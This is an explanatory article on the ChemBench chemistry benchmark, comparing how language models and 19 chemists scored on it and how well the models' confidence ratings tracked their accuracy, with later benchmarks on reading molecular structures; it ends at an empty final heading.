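# How well language models and chemists know when they are right: the ChemBench comparison

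## What did ChemBench ask, and whom did it ask?

ChemBench is a set of 2,788 chemistry questions, with software for testing large language models on them. These models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kevin Jablonka's research group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, in Germany, built ChemBench with colleagues elsewhere and published it in *Nature Chemistry* in May 2025. The team also gave part of the set to 19 chemists. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models scored higher than all 19 chemists, but that most models' confidence ratings were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Both results depend heavily on the questions and how the team marked the answers.

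### Why the team built it

Jablonka, the group leader, had been training language models on chemistry and needed a way to tell how good they were. He could not find a suitable existing test, according to his account in *Behind the ChemBench Paper*. The members of his newly founded group therefore began collecting and reviewing questions every day. The job had looked like a few weeks' work, but it took months.

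Existing tests of language models covered little chemistry. Only two of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, a large shared collection of such tests, were classified as related to chemistry. People who built chemical language models mostly tested them on narrow predictions, such as a molecule's solubility or melting point, which cover only a small part of a chemistry degree.

Mirza and colleagues were also concerned about safety. Students already use chatbots, perhaps even to prepare experiments, and members of the public may ask one whether a chemical is dangerous. Many of them cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so misleading information could lead to injury.

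The ChemBench team looked for chemists to take the same test as the models because nobody knew whether 20, 50 or 80 percent correct was impressive.

### The questions

The team wrote or collected 1,039 of the questions by hand. Many came from university exams, exercise sheets and question banks, including the bank for the certification exam under Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance. The team used programs to help generate the other 1,749 from selected data in chemical databases. For instance, a program can turn each entry in a database of hazard labels into a question about which labels a compound carries.

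At least two scientists other than the contributor reviewed each question, and the team ran automated checks for formatting errors. The team also added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to filter the questions out of models' training data. This only works if developers do the filtering.

ChemBench's question groups include chemistry olympiad problems, oxidation states, molecular symmetry, polymer chemistry, the compatibility of chemicals with one another, and GHS pictograms, the standard hazard symbols on chemical labels. These groups appear in LamaLab's *API Reference*, the documentation that Jablonka's lab publishes for the ChemBench software.

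Of the 2,788 questions, 2,544 are multiple choice and 244 are open-ended. For the open-ended questions, the model has to supply the answer itself, and the scoring code expects a number. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) object to the weight of multiple choice, because a model can often reach the right option by ruling out the others, without working through the chemistry. So they built a rival test of 816 short-answer questions.

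Runcie and colleagues also counted the ChemBench questions by topic. Their list leaves out analytical chemistry, which should account for most or all of the 154 questions missing from their total.

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Chemical preference | 1,000 |
| Toxicity and safety | 675 |
| Organic chemistry | 429 |
| Physical chemistry | 165 |
| Analytical chemistry | about 150 |
| General chemistry | 149 |
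| Inorganic chemistry | 92 |
| Materials science | 84 |
| Technical chemistry | 40 |

Preference and safety questions together make up 60 percent of ChemBench, so the overall score depends mostly on those two topics.

ChemBench's preference questions come from an earlier study, in which Choung and colleagues showed 35 medicinal chemists pairs of molecules and asked which they would rather pursue early in the search for a drug. The chemists were supposed to answer quickly, by intuition. ChemBench reuses 1,000 of these pairs and marks a model correct if it picks the molecule the chemist picked, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

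The team also labeled each question by hand for its difficulty and the skills it requires. "Calculation" means that a person would need a calculator. "Knowledge" means nontrivial facts, such as the official hazard statements for a chemical, and "reasoning" means several steps of inference. "Intuition" covers judgments such as those in the preference questions. A basic question requires nothing beyond high school knowledge, while an advanced one would take an expert several minutes or even hours.

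### What a model saw and what a chemist saw

Language models read text, so the team wrote ChemBench's molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text, atom by atom. Ethanol is CCO, which lists two carbons and an oxygen and leaves the hydrogens implicit. Benzene is c1ccccc1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that bond to close the ring. One molecule can have several SMILES strings (OCC is also ethanol), and neighboring atoms in a large molecule may be far apart in its string.

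Some ChemBench questions ask how many signals a compound would show in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. A signal is a peak, or group of peaks, from one set of equivalent atoms. The hydrogens in ethanol give three signals. A model asked this would receive a line of text with ethanol written as CCO and an instruction to put its final answer between opening and closing answer tags. It would put a number there for this question, and the letters of its chosen options for a multiple-choice question.

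Most chemists do not read SMILES easily, so the team built a website that drew the molecules and displayed the equations properly. The models and the chemists therefore faced slightly different tasks when a question depended on the shape of a molecule.

ChemBench labels the molecules, equations and units in each question so that its software can format the question for different models. Galactica, for example, was trained on scientific text with special markers around molecules. The software can add such markers for models trained with them and remove them for other models.

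### How the team marked the answers

Software marks the replies by finding the answer tags and extracting the letters or number between them. It handles scientific notation and "one" in place of 1. If that fails, a language model reads the reply and extracts the answer. Mirza and colleagues chose to score only the text a system returns because many commercial systems provide nothing else, and because a user would act on that text.

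ChemBench marks each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. If a question lists five hazard pictograms and three belong on a certain bottle, a model must pick exactly those three. Picking only two of them, or all three plus a fourth, scores zero, the same as picking only wrong ones. For numerical answers, LamaLab's published scoring code by default accepts anything less than 1 percent away from the correct value, so a small count, such as the number of NMR signals, must be exact. If a model refuses to answer, the code retries once and scores a second refusal as zero.

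Mirza and colleagues treated each chemist as if he or she were another model, so the strict scoring applied to both. But it affects how the confidence results should be read. If a model gives two of the three pictograms and rates its confidence at 4 out of 5, its answer is mostly right but counts as a confident mistake.

### ChemBench-Mini, the models and the chemists

Mirza and colleagues compared the models with the chemists on ChemBench-Mini, a set of 236 questions drawn from the full 2,788. Putting thousands of questions to a commercial model is expensive, and they cite a cost of more than $10,000 for a single run of another well-known benchmark. Few volunteers would answer all 2,788 questions either. To make the smaller set, the team kept every question labelled "advanced", then sampled at most three questions for each combination of skill and topic. They left out all intuition questions.

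The resulting set, ChemBench-Mini, has a better balance of topics than the full set and leans toward hard questions. It also leaves out the preference questions, which make up more than a third of ChemBench. A model's scores on the two sets therefore measure different things.

The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The main ones are:

- o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers
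- GPT-4, an older OpenAI model
- Claude-3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic
- Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which its maker, Meta, lets anyone download
- PaperQA2, a system that searches the scientific literature before it replies.

The team ran all models at a setting that selects the most probable next piece of text at every step, which removes most of the randomness. Körner adds in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, the university's announcement of the study, that the team tested two systems with access to outside tools and that neither performed as well as the best models. Newer models have replaced all of these, so their scores don't describe current models.

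The chemists were 19 volunteers, most of them doctoral students. They answered ChemBench-Mini questions online, and for some questions they could use tools such as web search.

### What "confidence" means here

Mirza and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could identify which of their answers were likely to be right, because wrong answers would do less harm if they came with a warning. They asked some of the best-performing models to rate their confidence with a whole number from 1 to 5. A model's *stated confidence* is the rating it gives, in words or numbers, when asked how sure it is.

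Weather forecasters do something similar when they give a 70 percent chance of rain. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 such days, and the forecaster's other percentages match the outcomes equally well, the forecasts have good *calibration*, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If it rains on only half of the days given a 90 percent chance, the forecasts show *overconfidence*, meaning that the confidence is higher than the accuracy warrants.

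*Discrimination* is the degree to which a forecaster gives higher chances of rain on days that turn out wet than on days that stay dry. A forecaster can be well calibrated without it. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who announces a 30 percent chance every morning will be perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecast won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A forecaster who says 95 percent before every wet day and 85 percent before every dry one discriminates perfectly but is far too confident that it will rain. For a language model, the event being forecast is that the answer is right.

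These definitions are hard to apply to a scale from 1 to 5, because a 4 does not correspond to a specific percentage. Mirza and colleagues used a looser standard, under which ratings are well calibrated if the share of right answers rises with the level of confidence. By the definitions above, that is closer to a test of discrimination. A model could pass it with only 40 percent of its answers right at a rating of 5, as long as the share was lower still at each lower rating.

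### Another dataset with the same name

A second dataset is also called ChemBench, which complicates looking up newer scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) released it in *ChemLLM*, alongside a chemistry model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It has 4,100 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer, covering nine tasks on molecules and reactions. The tasks include converting one chemical name into another, matching a molecule with its description, and predicting a reaction's product, its yield, or the right solvent or temperature.

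The Jena set mostly does not cover those topics. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) points out that the set is no substitute for testing a model directly on reaction products, yields or synthetic routes. A high score on one ChemBench is therefore weak evidence of how a model would score on the other.

Some people who use the Shanghai data distinguish it by name from the Jena benchmark. AI4Chem, which published the data, calls it ChemBench-4K, and *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) uses nearly the same name. But Bud Ecosystem's copy of the same 4,100 questions is called just *ChemBench*. The Jena software complicates matters further because, according to LamaLab's *Welcome to ChemBench*, it now also tests models that read images.

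The quickest way to tell which ChemBench a source means is to check the number of questions. *Intern-S1* (2025), which presents a scientific model, reports 2,788, the size of the Jena set. Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, part of an open collection of model tests, lists 2,786 because the public copy of the Jena data no longer contains two duplicates. Topic names also identify the set. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) breaks its results down into topics such as technical chemistry and chemical preference, which only the Jena set has. The number of categories doesn't distinguish the sets, because both have nine.

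## Where did the models score higher than the chemists?

Mirza and colleagues found that the best model on ChemBench-Mini, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the best of the 19 chemists, and that many weaker models also outscored the average chemist. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, the best chemist got at most a little over half of the questions right, but hard questions and strict marking lowered all the scores.

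The chemists had some help from tools, including the drawing program ChemDraw, while Jablonka told Körner that most of the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. But the questions ranged far beyond any one chemist's specialty.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which a chemistry group could download and run on its own machines, scored nearly as high as the leading closed models. Larger models generally scored higher, so Mirza and colleagues expected some further improvement from size alone.

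### Scores by topic

Many models did well on the general and technical chemistry questions in ChemBench-Mini but much worse on analytical chemistry and on toxicity and safety. Many of the analytical questions ask for the number of NMR signals, and even o1-preview got only 22 percent of those right.

Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a news report on the preprint, says that the models outperformed the chemists in every topic area. The published paper claims only that the leading models did better on specific questions in many topics.

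Refusals lowered some of the scores slightly. Commercial models may decline to answer a question about cyanides, for example. But refusals probably don't explain much of the weakness on safety. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* later reported that the provider's content filter caused errors on only five questions when its own system was run on the full ChemBench set.

The original scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, but newer results exist for the full set of questions. In *S1-NexusAgent*, Pang, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected scores from the ChemBench leaderboard and added those of their own agent, a system in which language models plan a task, then carry it out by writing code and calling search tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 2024 model, a 2025 model and the agent.

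| Topic | GPT-4o | Claude-3.7 Sonnet | S1-NexusAgent with Claude-4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chemistry | 81 | 91 | 97 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| Organic chemistry | 76 | 84 | 94 |
| Materials science | 75 | 76 | 91 |
| Technical chemistry | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Physical chemistry | 72 | 82 | 90 |
| Chemical preference | 59 | 60 | 84 |
| Analytical chemistry | 56 | 65 | 92 |
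| Toxicity and safety | 44 | 48 | 77 |
| **All questions** | **61** | **66** | **86** |

The chemists never answered the full set, so these figures can't be used to update the comparison with them. The weak topics are the same as on ChemBench-Mini, at least for the two models working without tools. The agent scores 20 points higher overall than Claude-3.7 Sonnet, and about 16 of those points come from preference and safety, the two largest topics.

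Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable when they come from different sources. *Intern-S1* reports 82 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 83 percent for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, all models from 2025, which looks like a large jump from the 66 percent in the table. But it also reports 61 percent for Qwen3-8B, which would put a model small enough to run on a good home computer level with GPT-4o.

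A different way of averaging might explain this. The leaderboard counts every question equally, so the two large, difficult topics pull the overall score down. If each of the nine topics counted equally, the leaderboard score of DeepSeek-V3.1 would rise from 66 to 75 percent, and *Intern-S1* reports almost exactly that score for another DeepSeek model. The Jena group's own scores have also changed. An early leaderboard, LamaLab's *ChemBenchmark*, lists GPT-4o at 47 percent and no model above 50.

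### Why textbook questions were easier

The models tended to do better on ChemBench questions taken from undergraduate textbooks than on some of the questions that the team generated from databases. The same contrast appears within chemical safety, where the models did poorly overall but would have passed a German certification exam on handling dangerous chemicals, judging by the questions sampled from it.

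Mirza and colleagues suggest that the models do worse when a question requires more reasoning or lies further from their training data. A standard problem about the pH of a buffer appears in hundreds of textbooks and on many websites, often with a worked solution. The hazard statements for an obscure amine may appear only in a database entry and a few safety data sheets. A model's training data may therefore contain many versions of the buffer problem but very few mentions of the amine's hazard statements.

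The gap between textbook and generated questions probably has causes other than familiarity. Questions generated from hazard databases often have several correct options, so all-or-nothing marking makes them harder. Other generated questions require the model to work out a structure from a SMILES string. The answer to a textbook question is usually a single number or option. So the gap is consistent with models relying on material they have seen before, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

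### Why searching the literature did not help

PaperQA2, an agent from the research organization FutureHouse, lets a language model look up facts it lacks in scientific papers. It turns the question into a keyword search, collects papers, splits them into passages and ranks the passages. A language model then summarizes the top-ranked passages and scores their relevance before the system writes an answer. PaperQA2 can also revise its search or follow citations from one paper to another.

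This works well when the answer is in a paper. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about findings in the main text of research papers. It got 66 percent right. People who had or were working toward a doctorate in biology or a related field got 68 percent, with about a week to work and full access to the internet. Counting only the questions each chose to answer, PaperQA2 was right 85 percent of the time and the people 74 percent.

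On ChemBench, PaperQA2 did not overcome the models' weakness on questions that depend on specific facts. Mirza and colleagues think that it was probably searching the wrong sources. Few papers list a compound's official hazard labels, which are in databases such as PubChem, a free catalog of chemical compounds from the US National Institutes of Health, and Gestis, the hazardous-substance database of Germany's statutory accident insurers. PaperQA2 could not search these databases, but the chemists used them on the questions where they were allowed tools.

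Results from later systems partly support this explanation. The agent in *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science*, built for catalyst research, looks up publications in a repository run by the US Department of Energy. It got 42 percent on toxicity and safety, slightly below the best models without tools. S1-NexusAgent, which can use specialized scientific tools as well as papers and web pages, got 77 percent. It still got 70 percent when a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote and ran its code, while much stronger models working from memory got 48 percent. Pang and colleagues credit the improvement on safety questions to retrieval. But their agent searches so many kinds of sources that the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from chemical databases.

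Tools can also lower a model's score. On the ChemBench leaderboard, GPT-4o drops from 61 to 51 percent when run as an agent using ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Its safety score also falls, from 44 to 37.

### The preference test

Relative to their other abilities, the models did worst at judging which of two molecules a medicinal chemist would prefer, a task with no textbook answer. Medicinal chemists constantly have to decide which of many possible molecules to make and test next, and they rely partly on intuition built up over years. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to capture that intuition by asking 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules. The chemists gave more than 5,000 answers over several months, and ChemBench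 reuses their choices. Earlier studies had asked chemists to rate molecules on a scale, but a rating can depend heavily on what the chemist saw before. Choosing between two molecules partly avoids this problem.

Mirza and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 pairs for which they could obtain both systematic chemical names and SMILES, and asked the models the same question. The models largely failed to match the chemists, and many did no better than random guessing, including models that excelled elsewhere on ChemBench.

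A perfect score was unrealistic because the chemists didn't always agree with one another either. In two preliminary rounds, Choung and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, and got 0.40 and 0.32. If chemists chose the left and right molecules about equally often, two chemists picked the same molecule about 70 percent of the time in the first round and 66 percent in the second. Individual chemists were more consistent, repeating their choice 79 to 100 percent of the time when they saw a pair again.

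A model that agreed with the chemists' preferences as often as a colleague does would therefore score about two-thirds. That estimate may be slightly high, because most of the 5,000 pairs came from later rounds, in which an algorithm selected the pairs predicted to be most informative, and those could well be harder to choose between.

Choung and colleagues showed that the chemists' choices did contain a learnable pattern by training a small neural network on them. The network gives each molecule a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a chemist will prefer one molecule to the other. On AUROC, a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, the network reached about 0.6 after training on 1,000 pairs. With 5,000 pairs, it passed 0.74 and was still improving. Its scores correlated only weakly with standard measures such as drug-likeness,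 so knowing those measures would not help a language model much in predicting chemists' preferences. Mirza and colleagues suggest training language models on the preferences directly.

The leaderboard scores are slightly more favorable to the models than the original finding. Someone who guesses on 1,000 pairs will usually get between 47 and 53 percent right. GPT-4o scored 59 percent and Claude-3.7 Sonnet scored 60, both clearly above that range, so their choices reflect some of what the chemists were responding to.

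S1-NexusAgent's 84 percent is much harder to interpret. It is well above the rate at which the Novartis chemists agreed with each other, so a shared sense of what makes a good molecule can hardly explain it. Pang and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning and the use of tools, but the same agent scored only 52 percent when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent may instead have had access to the answers. Choung and colleagues published the chemists' responses along with MolSkill, free software that contains their trained network. The responses may have been in Claude-4.5 Sonnet's training data, or the agent may have found them or run MolSkill. Until someone rules this out, the score is weak evidence that the system has learned a chemist's intuition.

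With Qwen3-8B running its code, S1-NexusAgent scored 39 percent on the preference test, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because many of its replies contained no usable choice. *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024) describes an earlier trial of the test, on 900 pairs, that guarded against this by forcing OpenAI's models and Claude-3 to answer with only "A" or "B".

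### Strong models or weak exams?

In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, Jablonka writes that he would try everything to recruit a student who did twice as well as everyone else on exams, so perhaps research groups should be equally eager to work with these models. But he adds that if the models do so well on the exams that chemistry departments give their students, the departments should also reconsider what the exams are for. The ChemBench paper leans toward this second view and suggests that the models' success may reveal more about the limitations of the questions than about the models.

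The recruitment argument depends on whether exam results predict performance on other work. For people they often do, because nobody can memorize enough solutions to handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems. A student who can solve them has usually learned methods that are also useful in the laboratory. A language model has read far more solved problems than any student, so its exam results are a less reliable guide. On ChemBench, for example, o1-preview outscored every chemist overall but got most of the NMR questions wrong. A group that adopted the model because of its total score would need to test it separately on each kind of task.

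The argument for changing exams is less convincing as it stands. Mirza and colleagues say that models will continue to outperform people at memorizing facts and solving routine problems, and that chemistry teaching should put more weight on critical reasoning. But an exam can still show what a student has learned even if it is a poor way to compare students with models. The team also included basic knowledge questions in ChemBench on the grounds that reasoning depends on knowledge, which is a reason to keep teaching and testing it. Whether chemists can safely leave such knowledge to a model depends on how well they would then catch its mistakes, which ChemBench did not test.

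Later benchmarks have tested more directly whether exam performance carries over to research. *FrontierScience* (2026) has a set of olympiad-style science questions and a set of research problems. Models generally did better in chemistry than in physics or biology on both sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on the olympiad questions and 25 percent on the research problems. Some of that gap must come from the research problems being harder, and they are also marked differently, with a grader awarding points for parts of an answer. Still, the olympiad score alone would have been a poor guide to the model's performance on the research problems.

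*Crucible* (2026) notes that researchers still measure chemical ability mostly by asking questions. It instead has agents carry out research tasks in software environments. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) asks models to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. Claude Opus 5 was right 65 percent of the time at its best setting, compared with 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50 percent for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

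## Why were questions about molecular structure hard for the models?

The model o1-preview answered only 22 percent of the questions about NMR signals correctly. To answer one from a SMILES string, a model has to reconstruct the molecule and work out which hydrogens are equivalent before it can count the signals. Mirza and colleagues report that the models also struggled with questions about the number of isomers, which are different molecules built from the same atoms.

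### Three xylenes

A hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, so chemists call a spectrum of a compound's hydrogens a proton NMR spectrum. The position of a hydrogen's signal depends on its surroundings, and the molecule's symmetry determines which hydrogens have equivalent surroundings.

The three xylenes, for example, each consist of a benzene ring with two methyl groups (CH3) attached, so each has six methyl hydrogens and four ring hydrogens. They differ only in the distance between the methyl groups.

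| Compound | SMILES | Methyl signals | Ring signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| para-xylene | Cc1ccc(C)cc1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| meta-xylene | Cc1cccc(C)c1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| ortho-xylene | Cc1ccccc1C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two methyl groups in each xylene give a single signal, because each group spins fast enough to make its three hydrogens equivalent and the molecule has a mirror plane that swaps the groups.

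The totals differ because of the ring hydrogens. In para-xylene, the methyl groups sit opposite each other. One mirror plane runs through both groups and a second runs between them. Reflecting across one or both planes can move any ring hydrogen to the position of any other, so all four share a signal.

Meta-xylene has only one such plane. It passes through the hydrogen between the methyl groups and the hydrogen on the opposite side of the ring, so each of these gives its own signal. The other two ring hydrogens are mirror images of each other and share a third signal. In ortho-xylene, where the methyl groups are neighbors, the plane passes between atoms, so the four ring hydrogens form two mirror-image pairs.

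The SMILES strings for para- and meta-xylene contain exactly the same characters. Moving "(C)" one place to the right turns the para string into the meta string and doubles the number of proton NMR signals. Neither string shows the molecule's mirror planes or its hydrogens. The chemists, who saw drawings, could often spot the symmetry at a glance.

### Hydrogens that only look equivalent

Besides mirror planes, non-equivalent hydrogens on the same carbon can complicate the count. 2-Butanol, CCC(C)O, is a chain of four carbons with an OH group on the second. It has six kinds of hydrogen, because the two hydrogens of its CH2 group are not equivalent. Counting one kind for each carbon and one for the oxygen would give only five.

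The neighboring carbon holds four different groups (H, OH, CH3 and the rest of the chain), which can be arranged in two mirror-image ways. If that arrangement stays fixed, replacing one of those two hydrogens with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, produces a molecule that is neither identical to nor a mirror image of the one produced by replacing the other. Chemists call such molecules diastereomers and the two original hydrogens *diastereotopic*. The hydrogens' surroundings differ no matter how freely the chain rotates, so each hydrogen has its own signal.

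In ethanol, the same replacements produce a pair of mirror images. The two CH2 hydrogens therefore share a signal in an ordinary solvent.

Mirza and colleagues describe the task as identifying the diastereotopically distinct protons, so the structure of 2-butanol determines the answer, even though the two CH2 signals might overlap in a real spectrum.

### Were the models relying on familiar molecules?

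Mirza and colleagues tested whether the models' accuracy depended on how complex the molecules were, as it should have if the models were working through the structures. Accuracy did not correlate with the measures of complexity they tried. They inferred that the models might be unable to reason about structures in the expected way, and might instead do well on molecules close to those in their training data.

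The first part of this inference is reasonable. Suppose a model processes a molecule atom by atom and handles each atom correctly 98 percent of the time. It would process a 10-atom molecule without a mistake about 82 percent of the time, but a 30-atom molecule only about 55 percent. If accuracy stays flat as molecules grow more complex, the models probably weren't following a procedure like this.

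The second part has much less support. Simple molecules such as ethanol and toluene appear in far more textbooks and web pages than complicated ones, so a model that relied on familiarity should also do worse on complex molecules, unless the molecules in the questions were all about equally obscure. Neither explanation easily accounts for why performance did not fall as molecules became more complex.

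One possible reason scores showed no clear decline with molecular complexity is that complexity, depending on how it is measured, may have little to do with how hard a question is. Neopentane and 2-butanol each have five atoms other than hydrogen, but neopentane is so symmetrical that its 12 hydrogens give a single NMR signal, while 2-butanol's 10 hydrogens give six. Low scores also leave little room for a decline. If a model gets about a fifth of the questions right, some of them by luck, random variation could easily hide a modest trend.

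The models may also have failed at an earlier step, reading the SMILES string. When Runcie and colleagues asked models to count the carbon atoms in such strings, GPT-4o got 4 percent right. A model that misreads strings this often will usually go wrong before it gets to the molecule's symmetry.

Runcie and colleagues also found signs that models use shortcuts other than recalling a similar molecule. Chemistry software normally writes SMILES in a standard order, called canonical, but it can also start from a random atom. In one task, models had to count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms. The canonical strings always began at one of the marked atoms, so a model could often infer the distance from the other atom's position in the string. When the team randomized the strings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by about 40 percent. A model can use such a shortcut even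 on a molecule it has never encountered.

In later tests, accuracy usually does fall as molecules become more complex. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against the molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, found this in nearly all models. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026) found that an agent identified molecules from their spectra less often as the number of atoms and distinct carbon environments rose. The trend was noisy for the largest molecules because there were few of them.

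By Mirza and colleagues' standard, newer models look more like they are reasoning about structures. But familiarity predicts the same decline, so questions that a model is very unlikely to have seen provide stronger evidence. In Runcie and colleagues' atom-mapping task, the model gets two scrambled SMILES strings for the same molecule and has to match every atom between them. GPT-4o never succeeded, while o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting got 56 percent right and handled molecules of up to 24 atoms. Familiarity with the molecules can hardly explain o3-mini's performance, though it may have contributed to the 2024 results.

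A direct test of the original inference would compare common and obscure molecules of the same size and symmetry. If familiarity matters, the models should do better on the common ones.

### Confident mistakes about structure

Jablonka told Körner that the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, and that this was "particularly noticeable" when they interpreted structures, for example to predict NMR spectra. He said the models seemed to give clear answers even when they had made fundamental errors.

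The statement comes from Jablonka, who heads the group that ran the tests, but the university's announcement gives no figures to support it. The *Nature Chemistry* article gives average confidence ratings for two examples, both about chemical safety. It is also unclear whether Jablonka meant the 1-to-5 ratings or the way the answers read. The answer to an NMR question is just a number, and "5" looks equally definite whether the model worked through the symmetry or guessed. A model could give that answer and still rate its confidence at 2.

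### How far accuracy has moved

Models have become much better at reading structures since 2024, but the main later tests do not repeat ChemBench's signal-counting task, so there is no newer score to compare directly with the 22 percent.

ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions from Runcie and colleagues, is the most similar to ChemBench's questions about molecular structure. Software generated the questions, and the models had to answer without tools. The eight tasks include counting carbons and rings, finding shortest paths, mapping atoms, naming molecules and predicting the products of reactions. Three of the models were reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. At their highest settings, they got 50 to 57 percent right. Models that answered without such steps got 3 to 7 percent.

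Its NMR task is the reverse of ChemBench's. The model receives simulated proton and carbon spectra with a molecular formula, and must write the structure as SMILES. For molecules with up to 10 atoms other than hydrogen, the reasoning models got 73 to 94 percent right, and the other models got 20 to 30 percent. Larger molecules were much harder. Even with additional spectra showing which atoms are near each other, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 10 of 50, although one of the 10 had 25 atoms other than hydrogen.

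o3-mini's accuracy at writing a molecule's systematic name dropped from 39 to 9 percent when the molecule contained fused rings, which share a bond. Giving a related model, o4-mini, the ability to run code raised its overall score from 52 to 66 percent. For the counting and mapping tasks, it almost always used RDKit, a standard chemistry program that can compute such answers directly. The simplest tasks soon became easy even without tools. In Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, one of the test's makers writes that GPT-5 was essentially perfect at counting carbons and rings.

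**onepot-Bench 0**, from August 2026, has a similar component called ChemAbacus. Each of its 800 questions gives one molecule as SMILES and asks for a property, such as its weight, its functional groups or its number of rotatable bonds. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, 96.4 percent, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable refused. GPT-5.6 Sol counted rings perfectly but got only about 65 percent of the questions on hydrogen-bond donors right, while the older GPT-5.5 got nearly all of them right. The newer model may have used a different definition, since an NH2 group can count as one donor or two.

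Reading molecular structures well did not make the models good at predicting how molecules would react. *onepot-Bench 0* compared the models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on reactions from the company's laboratory. Logistic regression, trained on the company's earlier data, beat every language model on seven of the eight types of reaction. When the models had to choose which of two catalysts was more likely to work, none did significantly better than chance, although the test had only 95 pairs.

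Most models outside the Claude family also predicted too often that reactions would succeed. This is different from overconfidence in the sense used here, because a model may give those predictions low confidence ratings.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judgments closer to those a chemist makes at the bench. Eight models received an account of an experiment and evidence such as photographs, spectra and instrument readings, and had to explain what was happening or what to do next. On the NMR questions, they earned between 30.2 and 48.0 percent of the available points.

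These percentages are based on points earned, not on the share of answers that were right. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, with up to three points available, and two language models applied it. One of them was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the highest NMR score. The judges didn't know which model had written an answer, and their marks agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample, but that sample contained only Claude's answers. The questions were also hard for people. Five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9 percent on 100 of the organic synthesis questions. The NMR scores don't rule out that models read structures much better than in 2024, because a model can understand a molecule well and still misjudge a messy spectrum of it.

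**MedChemBench** tests both reading structures and making decisions, and shows the contrast between them. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced it in November 2026. Its 99 problems come from 117 papers and patents. Most describe a point in a real drug project and give the model a biological target, a set of compounds and some of the results. The marks cover assembling structures, explaining evidence, ranking or choosing compounds, and predicting their properties.

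According to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark's release, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4 percent of the credit for structures but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical properties. Its overall score was 84.5 percent, so the two weaker areas can account for at most about a third of the total credit.

One structure problem asked models to join a central piece and two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all ten attempts, building a ring of only 15 atoms, and GPT-5.6 Luna split the molecule into two unconnected pieces. Both models made errors in basic connectivity. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from the same company, succeeded in all ten attempts.

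In a harder problem, the model had to predict how three related compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research, would differ in how strongly they worked inside cells, how easily they crossed a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes broke them down. In experiments, one compound worked at a lower dose, while another crossed the barrier more easily and lasted longer. Such results are difficult to deduce from structure alone, so medicinal chemists usually have to make the compounds and measure them. OpenAI also cautions that the models' training data may have included some of the published sources.

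### What the newer tests leave out

None of these four tests reports how confident the models were. The LabOPBench instructions even discourage expressing doubt by telling the model to give one main cause and one solution for each part of a question, without listing alternatives.

Runcie and colleagues put the ChemIQ questions to o3-mini five times at its highest setting. It answered 33 percent of the questions correctly all five times and 29 percent incorrectly all five times, and its results on the other 38 percent varied. Useful confidence ratings would be high for the first group, low for the second and in between for the rest. Nobody asked o3-mini for ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have told the groups apart.

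Higher accuracy doesn't make a model better at judging its own answers. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence rating of 95 percent. On a task where it is right 22 percent of the time, it is badly overconfident. If a newer version is right 95 percent of the time, the same ratings are perfectly calibrated, even though they still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a chemist then asks the newer version to choose between compounds, where it might be right only half the time, a 95 percent rating would again be far too high.

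## Did the models' stated confidence track whether they were right?

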